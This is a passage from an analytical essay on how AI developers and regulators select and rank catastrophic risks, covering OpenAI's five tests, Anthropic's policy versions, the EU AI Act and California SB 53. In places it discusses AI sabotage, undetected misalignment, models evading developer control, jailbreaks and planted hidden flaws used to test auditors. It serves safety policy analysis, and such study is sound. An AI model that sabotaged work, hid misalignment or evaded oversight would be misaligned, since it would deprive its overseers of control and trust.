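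The Frontier Model Forum is also more explicit about unlikely events. It states that a risk can be credible without being likely, and that some disasters are large enough to include even at low probabilities. It says developers should still avoid becoming "overly speculative", but gives no rule for where speculation begins.

Its feature of marginal risk raises a problem about baselines. A company can compare each new model with a fixed date, as OpenAI does with 2021, or with whatever else is available when the model comes out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises the yearly chance of an attack by 10% compared with the model before it, and a company ignores any increase below 25%. No model ever exceeds the limit, but after eight models the chance has more than doubled:

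1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14

A fixed baseline prevents this. But a careful company may then have to hold back a model while a rival sells one that is just as dangerous, so the company loses business and nobody is safer. OpenAI's compromise is to keep the 2021 baseline for choosing categories, but to let itself relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition is weak if the rival has almost no safeguards.

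OpenAI credits Meta with helping to inspire the five tests. The early 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, which OpenAI drew on, had four tests. An outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta had no separate test for measurability, but it had a similar requirement, since an outcome counted as plausible only if the company could simulate a threat scenario for it. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to what a model would have to do to make them possible.

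Meta selected only two domains using its tests, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It did not include AI self-improvement, which OpenAI judged two months later to pass a nearly identical set of tests. The companies either disagreed about the facts or interpreted the tests differently. Either way, the tests left a lot to judgment, so to explain its list, a company needs to publish how it judged each risk against its criteria as well as the criteria themselves.

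Google DeepMind uses a simpler rule in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part, which it calls a critical capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. The framework has no separate test for permanence. This may be one reason it covers harmful manipulation, which is often slow and sometimes reversible.

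| Framework | Domains | How a risk gets in | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Passes five tests | Research Category |
| Frontier Model Forum | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks; autonomous behavior | Shares four features | Included |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Has a path to severe harm that needs a definable level of capability | Included |
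| Meta, early 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Passes four tests | Not included |

### The argument for permanence

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes the best-known argument for giving permanent harm extra weight. If humanity can recover from a disaster, the survivors rebuild, and the long-term future may be about as good as it would have been anyway, but a permanent disaster also takes away everything that would have come later.

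Bostrom borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion, the second war kills 80 million more people than the first, an increase of about 1%. But if the survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, the second also prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom's cautious estimate of what is at stake assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years. With lifetimes of 100 years, that makes:

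(1 billion people × 1 billion years) ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives

On this estimate, reducing the chance of a permanent catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Someone who thinks we owe little to people who may never exist won't find that number persuasive. Bostrom has another argument that relies on it less. He argues that people don't yet know what the best future would look like, so they should protect their ability to find out and change course. A recoverable disaster leaves that ability in place, even if it is terrible for those who live through it.

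Multiplying probability by the number of future lives also gives too much weight to very unlikely extinction scenarios. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a one in ten billion chance of extinction scores the same as the certain deaths of a million people. Nobody can tell a chance of one in ten billion from one in a trillion, so the ranking would depend on the least reliable numbers. Entry tests handle this better because they let permanence help a risk onto the list without multiplying by the number of future lives.

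OpenAI's word "irremediable" covers much more than Bostrom's idea of permanence. An attack that killed 5,000 people could pass OpenAI's tests and would be permanent for the victims and their families, but humanity would recover. Bostrom's argument strongly supports tracking engineered pandemics, or AI systems that permanently escape human control. It gives no reason to rank the attack that killed 5,000 above a slower harm that killed the same number. To justify that ranking, a company needs the separate argument that fast harms leave no time to react.

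### Harm that builds up slowly

Some researchers object that the most permanent harms may also be the slowest. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms caused by AI, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms reinforce one another and weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. A list of sudden disasters would include the final shock, perhaps a cyberattack, but omit most of the harms that left society unable to survive it.

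*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose the ability to steer its own future without a sudden shock, even if no AI system ever rebelled. Governments and companies now listen to ordinary people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, people lose some of their leverage. Each step might look reasonable, as when a company replaces staff to keep up with a competitor. Losing power in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in the next, because people with less money tend to have less political influence.

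This argument is about what could happen, and its weakest step is the assumption that people wouldn't stop it in time. Voters who saw their influence shrinking could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for humans, but Kulveit and colleagues expect any country or company that holds back to lose out to its competitors. Both views have some historical support, and nothing that companies currently measure would show which is right about AI.

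OpenAI's criterion already answers the objection on paper, because a risk only has to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a slow harm that nobody can repair should pass. OpenAI has included one gradual process for roughly this reason. It tracks AI self-improvement separately because it considers a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration of research a "potentially irremediable risk". Faster research isn't an immediate disaster, but it may move too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it.

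Most slow harms would have more trouble. OpenAI applies the test to an outcome "once realized", but a harm that accumulates may have no such moment. Take the engineers who can run a power grid without AI. Suppose 5% of those remaining leave every year without being replaced, and the skill can be rebuilt only while at least 40% of the original number are still working:

- After 17 years, 41.8% remain, and the loss is repairable.
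- After 18 years, 39.7% remain, and it isn't.

For 17 years, the damage so far would not be irremediable, so the risk would meet the test only in the year when it became too late to act. OpenAI could avoid this problem by judging where a trend leads instead of the damage already done, which its wording allows. But it would then need to forecast society over two decades, and that forecast would be much harder to defend than a laboratory result.

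OpenAI's requirements that a risk be measurable and net new are a bigger obstacle for gradual disempowerment. OpenAI's evaluations measure what one model can do, while gradual disempowerment depends on how thousands of organizations use many models from different companies. A perfectly honest and obedient model could contribute to it as much as a dangerous one. The harm might not count as net new either, since machines have replaced workers for centuries. Allowing a harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable therefore helps to include a slow harm that OpenAI can watch inside its own laboratories, such as self-improvement, but does very little for harms that build up across a whole society.

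A company can reasonably leave such harms out of its framework. OpenAI's safeguards consist largely of refusing dangerous requests, monitoring use and guarding its models against theft, and none of these would help when every customer is asking for something legitimate. But harms missing from the list aren't necessarily smaller. The expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization by 2030 at 18%, and none of OpenAI's Tracked Categories covers that risk.

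### Unexplained likelihoods and thresholds

Because OpenAI's tests don't include likelihood, they can favor the smaller of two risks by expected damage. Suppose one risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people, and another has an even chance each year of killing 500:

- Rare disaster: 1/10,000 × 5,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year
- Frequent disaster: 1/2 × 500 = 250 expected deaths a year

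The rare disaster can pass the test of severity and the frequent one can't, even though the frequent one's expected toll is 500 times as high. OpenAI could reply that governments, insurers and its own staff would soon notice the frequent disaster, whereas nobody would prepare for the rare one without a special effort. That is a decent reason to have a separate framework for rare disasters, but it doesn't help with choosing among them, because a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance still get the same treatment.

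OpenAI considers likelihood later, once a model reaches a threshold. It then examines the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, and it releases the model only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In its newer document, OpenAI reports estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it doesn't say what probability would be low enough, so outsiders can't tell whether two releases met the same standard. Anthropic does include likelihood among its criteria for choosing threat models.

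Someone at OpenAI has to decide whether a pathway is likely enough to prepare for. Publishing a precise probability limit would suggest more knowledge than anyone has, but critics could challenge a published range and the reasons behind it, even if the range were as wide as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year".

OpenAI's two capability thresholds also need more explanation. High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and requires safeguards before release, while Critical capability could open an unprecedented route and requires safeguards during development too. A model can reach Critical in self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate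 safeguards. If each generation took five weeks, the model could remain at High, for which the framework requires only stronger security controls. OpenAI explains that its oversight might not keep up with a major acceleration, but not why it set the limit at four weeks rather than five.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post about the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category that triggers safeguards against misaligned models. It is odd that self-improvement does not, since OpenAI tracks it largely because of what it could mean for human control. The post also objects that the framework contains very little about the evaluations used to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A strict threshold could protect less than a looser one with a demanding test if its own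 test makes it easy to conclude that a model falls below it.

The same post pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company was still promising the update. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol as Critical in cybersecurity and released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

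## Weighing how much can be done about a risk

OpenAI can put a risk on its main list without knowing how to reduce it, because none of its five tests covers what a remedy would cost or whether it would work. That is reasonable for a list of dangers to watch. But anyone with money to spend needs to know both how large each risk is and where additional effort would reduce risk the most. The largest risk may have no known remedy or may already have thousands of people working on it, while a smaller one may need only a modest sum that it doesn't yet have.

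### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A common way to choose where to spend comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good. The method uses three factors:

- *Importance* is the benefit of solving 1% of the problem.
- *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that goes away when the resources spent on it grow by 1%.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which a fixed sum, such as $1 million, would increase those resources.

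Multiplying them gives the benefit of the next million dollars:

benefit of $1 million = (benefit ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ $1 million)

This definition of tractability is narrower than the usual one, which is how much a given effort would reduce a risk. The usual definition corresponds to the narrower one multiplied by neglectedness, since the same million dollars can double one field's budget and barely change another's.

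In the invented example below, the smaller risk deserves the next million.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | $10 billion a year | $1 billion a year |
| Current spending | $1 billion a year | $10 million a year |
| Importance: benefit of solving 1% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more resources | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neglectedness: increase from another $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
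| Benefit of the next $1 million | $2 million | $10 million |

The larger risk does ten times as much damage and is twice as tractable, but at current spending the next million dollars does five times as much good against the smaller one. This advantage holds only at current spending. If the smaller risk's budget grew to $50 million and nothing else changed, another million would be a 2% increase worth $2 million, the same as a million spent on the larger risk.

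Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest and most useful steps. It can be a poor guide when a remedy works only above a minimum scale, as with a vaccine, which protects nobody until it is finished. A field may also be neglected because people tried it and gave up for good reasons.

The main objection to the formula is that tractability is hard to estimate before anyone has tried to reduce the risk. Estimating it means predicting the effect of future work, and the most neglected risks have the fewest past attempts to learn from. Budgets can be added up, and experts can argue about the size of a risk from its causes. If the smaller risk's tractability were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the next $1 million spent on it would be worth only $1 million, and should go to the larger risk instead. Nobody could rule out a tenfold error in a field with a dozen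 researchers. The expert panel's estimates of how far mitigations would lower each risk don't help much, because the experts weren't given a budget to base them on.

Anthropic learned how much it could do about some risks by trying to reduce them. Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old version with making Claude much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its safeguards, on questions about chemical and biological weapons. The work needed help from busy teams across the company, and a written goal got them to cooperate. Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, went less well. Karnofsky had urged companies to prioritize this and now has a better sense of how hard it is to keep out the strongest attackers.

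A sensible reply to the objection is to fund a small attempt first and count what is learned about tractability as part of the benefit. This works only if the attempt gives some sign of whether it succeeded.

### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic doesn't use the formula, but its reasons for choosing threat models mix the size of a risk with the usefulness of working on it. In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks should produce better safeguards, some of them reusable, than spreading its staff across many. It chooses those few by these criteria:

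- high potential damage combined with high likelihood;
- a clear role for AI, beyond the risk from other technologies and background conditions;
- a check against history, which lowers the priority of attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern;
- additional factors, including whether work on one threat would help with others and whether early warning is unlikely.

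The table applies these criteria to the four threat models. The entries on history and early warning are partly inference.

| | Sabotage by AI systems | Automated research | Known types of chemical and biological weapons | New chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Higher odds of a later catastrophe | Upset balance of power, or AI systems pursuing dangerous goals | Catastrophic attack by a person or small group | Could far exceed COVID-19 |
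| Role for AI | AI does the harm itself | AI does the research | AI supplies missing knowledge | AI replaces scarce specialists |
| History | No close precedent | New technology has shifted power before, but more slowly | Attacks have been rare | No close precedent |
| Help with other threats | Early practice with problems that later threats will bring | Large, since faster AI research could speed up every other threat | Defenses against misuse also help against new weapons | Shares those defenses |
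| Early warning | Poor if nobody notices the sabotage | Some, if people can measure the pace of progress | Some, if attackers ask a monitored model for help | Poor if a skilled team works in secret |

The check against history matters most for known types of weapons. Their mild record would be a reason not to treat them as a top risk, but Anthropic specifically expects change because AI could give amateurs the knowledge they lack. Sabotage and new weapons have almost no record to check. This creates an odd bias, because only threats with a mild record need an argument that the future will be different. Anthropic does call its threat model for new weapons "inherently uncertain".

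None of the criteria covers the cost of a remedy or how many people are already working on one. The closest is whether work on one threat helps with others. Suppose one $1 million project prevents $3 million of expected damage from sabotage and $2 million from automated research, while another prevents $4 million from weapons alone. The first project prevents more damage in total, but it would rank lower if Anthropic judged it only on sabotage.

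Anthropic's criteria would be easier to judge if the company also applied them publicly to the risks it leaves out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that version 3 of the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, without saying why. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The check against history could have led to that conclusion about cyberattacks, which are common but have rarely been catastrophic. Or the company may have thought it could do little about nuclear weapons that governments weren't already doing, which is not a reason about the size of the risk.

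### Sabotage at half the size

Anthropic includes sabotage on its list because it can make other catastrophes more likely. Sabotage that raises the chance of a catastrophe by half is about half as serious as the catastrophe itself. Anthropic calls the potential impact "nearly as big" as that of its other top threats. That is a high estimate for a 50% increase, but 50% is the minimum for the cases Anthropic prioritizes, and sabotage that doubled the chance would be as serious as the original catastrophe.

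By this reasoning, the importance of sabotage depends on the other threats. If governments and companies cut the underlying chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the same sabotage would add half a percentage point instead of a full one. Reducing one threat would therefore reduce another, so adding up separate scores for the four would be a mistake.

The likelihood of sabotage depends on how people use the models. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely where models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review what they do. It considers sabotage highly plausible where models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, although the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. This suggests that a company can reduce the risk fairly well if it is willing to keep people involved. Their involvement slows the work, and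 the slowdown grows as the models get better.

### What changed by the summer

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It keeps four thresholds, but the August risk report has only three threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this is because known and new weapons now share a heading. The report also replaces "sabotage" with the broader "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

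Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, revised in May, now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. The threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches it if the team can use the model to design and use a weapon that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would have required one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, this fixed date guards against risk creep.

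A model can reach the threshold for automated research by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold:

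9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic has had to clarify this rule twice since February. In April it explained that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough to meet the threshold, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if other obstacles halved the pace of research and AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace compared with a world without it, but the threshold wouldn't be met.

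Anthropic's reason is that the obstacles may continue to cancel out the help from AI, leaving no runaway acceleration to prepare for. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without reaching that threshold. The previous version of the policy had a lower threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promises to do this.

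### What one company can do alone

A government can sometimes do a lot about a risk that a single company can do almost nothing about. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is organized around this difference. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against theft and misuse, but it lists security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the most dangerous models only as a recommendation for the industry.

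The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its own models acceptably low. The new one attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which a careful company that stops may leave the field to careless ones. Invented numbers show when this would happen. Suppose a careful company adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four rivals add 1.2 points each:

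0.2 + (4 × 1.2) = 5.0

If the careful company pauses, its 0.2 points disappear. But its customers and researchers may move to the rivals, and if each rival's share rises by more than 0.05 points, the total goes up. The pause might instead alarm governments into passing rules that cut each rival's share by a tenth, which would lower the total to 4.32. The argument for a unilateral pause therefore depends mostly on how everyone else would respond.

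Karnofsky doubts that governments would respond in time, because a company may spend years unable to show whether a risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping amateurs build weapons. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work including a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a pause in these conditions would look like a false alarm, though it might be the best option in others.

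Karnofsky also thinks the old policy discouraged honesty. The policy appeared to require security against state-backed attackers once models reached certain capabilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought models could plausibly reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had reached the threshold would have been extremely disruptive, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't.

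Williams and Freund accept much of this but think the change has a real downside. A public pledge to pause makes it embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and an actual pause would be a more convincing alarm than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Anthropic also now begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas under the old policy it began with strong future protections and could relax them if rivals didn't match them.

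They still conclude that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one Anthropic probably wouldn't honor. Their most persuasive criticism is that the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability. Neither would put it far behind its rivals, so the collective action problem doesn't excuse leaving them out.

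Events in November complicated the argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

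So one company can slow down without waiting for the others, at least for a while. This is consistent with version 3.4, which lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should, but it weakens any claim that competition makes unilateral restraint pointless. However, the company itself chose how long to delay and could have chosen not to delay at all, which is what critics of the dropped pledge worry about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legislation to govern the pace of the whole industry. Earlier that year, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation.

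### Favoring what is easy to measure

Rankings that consider tractability tend to favor risks that people already know how to test or fix. OpenAI explicitly requires its main risks to be measurable. Anthropic has no such requirement, but ease of assessment still affects what it evaluates. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Two better reasons are that AI systems are probably strongest in that field and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats. Still, a model that transformed weapons research first might get too little attention.

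A measurable target can also draw effort away from better ways to reduce the same risk. Karnofsky, who rewrote Anthropic's policy, worries that the old security standard led the company to concentrate on a few prominent measures against the theft of model weights and neglect many small improvements that would have made it more secure in general. Karnofsky is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks, the old policy's clearest success, deserved all the work it got. That work addressed the risk of AI helping amateurs make weapons, which could be catastrophic but which Karnofsky doesn't rank among the very worst dangers from AI.

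One argument against working on an untestable risk is that the effort may achieve nothing without anyone finding out. Karnofsky says that preparing for the old policy's higher thresholds left the company with a choice between gradual improvements and "Hail Marys", long shots that would probably waste a lot of resources. A company that aims for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", as Karnofsky recommends, will usually choose the gradual improvements. Karnofsky also expects that if safety rules are too burdensome for the benefit they bring, staff will follow the letter of the rules but not their purpose, and will turn against safety work in general.

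Expected damage alone can't settle this. Suppose a company can spend $5 million in one of two ways. It can certainly remove 1% of a risk with an expected damage of $1 billion, which is worth $10 million. Or it can take a 1% chance of removing 1% of a risk with an expected damage of $100 billion:

1% × 1% × $100 billion = $10 million

The two are worth the same only if the long shot's chance of success really is 1%. At 5% it is worth five times as much, and at 0.1% it is worth a tenth as much and loses money. Without a test, a company could fund it for ten years and never learn which estimate was right.

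Choosing a measurable risk may also provide less certainty than it seems to. Anthropic chose AI research partly because it was easier to assess, but Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that showing a model hadn't crossed the old threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" risk rating for automated research. METR's review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

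Five days after that second review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes the stock-market filing, in which the company based its decision on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress". It had not observed the required acceleration in its current models. The day before the announcement, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But this means Anthropic relied on a forecast even in the field it had chosen for being easier to assess.

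If judgment is unavoidable even there, a lack of good tests is a weak reason to ignore a risk. Version 3 calls for a "strong argument" from developers that a risk is under control instead of specifying tests in advance. The August report takes this approach to misalignment. It claims, among other things, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and it supports its claims with evidence such as the company's experience with earlier models. Tests can't measure undetected misalignment because, by definition, they have all missed it. Outside reviewers can at least challenge particular steps in an argument, although the company and its critics may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

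Researchers can also make some untestable risks partly testable by training a hidden flaw into a model, then checking whether colleagues who don't know about the flaw can find it. If the colleagues usually fail, the company learns that its methods are poor before a real flaw does any damage, and it can measure whether more money improves them. Success is harder to interpret, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

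## Setting the threshold in law

When Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, it was applying its own rule to its own models. Lawmakers need thresholds they can enforce against a company that disagrees. They rarely number the risks in a law, but they rank them by attaching heavier duties to some than to others. A risk that triggers a ban ranks above one that requires only tests and paperwork, and a risk that triggers no duties ranks last.

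### The EU's four tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk:

- *Unacceptable risk* covers nine practices that the Act bans as clear threats to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. They include social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work, and apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.
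- *High risk* covers uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights but are also valuable, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Companies may sell these systems if they meet requirements on matters like documentation and human oversight.
- *Limited risk* brings transparency duties. For example, people have to know when they are talking to a chatbot.
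- *Minimal or no risk* covers everything else, such as spam filters, and brings no duties.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk in a fairly standard way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But nobody has to work out that combination to find a system's tier. A program that ranks ten applicants for a bakery and one that ranks a million for a multinational are both high-risk, because both sort job applications. This makes the rule easy to apply, since a company only needs to know what its system is for, but the tier is a poor guide to how much harm a particular system could do.

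When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, one criterion is how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Discrimination by a hiring program would therefore not be easily reversible in EU law, even if the employer could find the error and interview the applicant again. The same harm might not meet OpenAI's test of being instantaneous or irremediable. The Commission also has to weigh a system's likely benefits, which the severity scale in the expert survey left out.

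The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates when the law's duties take effect, which the tiers don't show.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; sexual images without consent | Eight bans in force since February 2025, the ninth since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, exams, credit | Duties start on December 2, 2027 |
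| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | Duties start on August 2, 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, AI-made images | In force since August 2, 2026; some older systems had until December 2 to comply with one rule on AI-made content |
| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Duties in force since August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

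Companies now have to disclose that a customer-service agent is a chatbot, but the high-risk rules won't apply to software that rejects job applicants for another year. The delay has more to do with late technical standards than with danger. The EU expected companies to meet the high-risk rules by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, so the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties. Until they start, ranking AI risks by the duties in force would put chatbots above hiring software, the reverse of their order in the Act's four tiers.

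### Systemic risk

The Act regulates general-purpose models by capability rather than by use, because the same model can plan a dinner or help attack a bank. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose *systemic risk*, the EU's legal term for large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

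The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its chapter on these models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- *chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons*, including making attacks easier or more damaging;
- *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
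- *cyber offence*, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure;
- *harmful manipulation*, which distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The first three closely match the domains that the Frontier Model Forum's members share. Manipulation is less common in company frameworks, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own a few months before the Code came out.

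Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and consider examples that range from major accidents to concentration of power and false content. They then check whether each candidate has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products and services that depend on the model.

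Six further characteristics count in favor of treating a risk as systemic:

- It grows with a model's capabilities.
- It grows with a model's reach, such as its number of users.
- It can happen quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond.
- It can cascade, setting off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

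Speed and difficulty of reversal also appear in OpenAI's tests, but here neither is required, so a slow harm is more likely to qualify. Power centralization, for example, could qualify despite being slow, because it probably grows with capability and reach and could be very hard to reverse.

The essential characteristics are a bigger obstacle, because they require a risk to be specific to the most advanced models. Concentration of power wouldn't meet that requirement if a company could concentrate just as much power with older models. Neither would bad advice that a cheap, mediocre model gives to 200 million people, however much damage it does. Recital 110, part of the AI Act's introduction, includes false and discriminatory content among possible systemic risks. But while a signatory has to assess the four named risks in any case, it can leave out false content if it concludes that the characteristics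 don't fit.

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must also define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This difference is another implicit ranking, and it may favor risks that companies can test for, as OpenAI's framework does.

The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They can use percentages and euros, or just words such as "unlikely" and "high". The Code doesn't set a number of deaths that makes a risk systemic, or a probability that makes one acceptable. Each company proposes its own limit, adds a safety margin and justifies the result to the EU's AI Office. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, so two signatories could accept very different levels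 of risk.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers to challenge such judgments. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations may be the least durable part of this arrangement. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years because it is fixed while training runs get bigger. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or to consider capabilities as well as computing power.

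### California and New York

California's law has the numbers that the EU's Code lacks. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

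- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large death toll isn't enough without one of these pathways. If a model gave a hospital network the wrong dose for a drug and 80 patients died, the death toll would be high enough. But the risk of such an accident wouldn't be catastrophic under California law, because an honest mistake doesn't involve murder, a weapon or an escape.

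"Foreseeable and material" rules out far-fetched scenarios but sets no minimum probability, so a company could reasonably read it as one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

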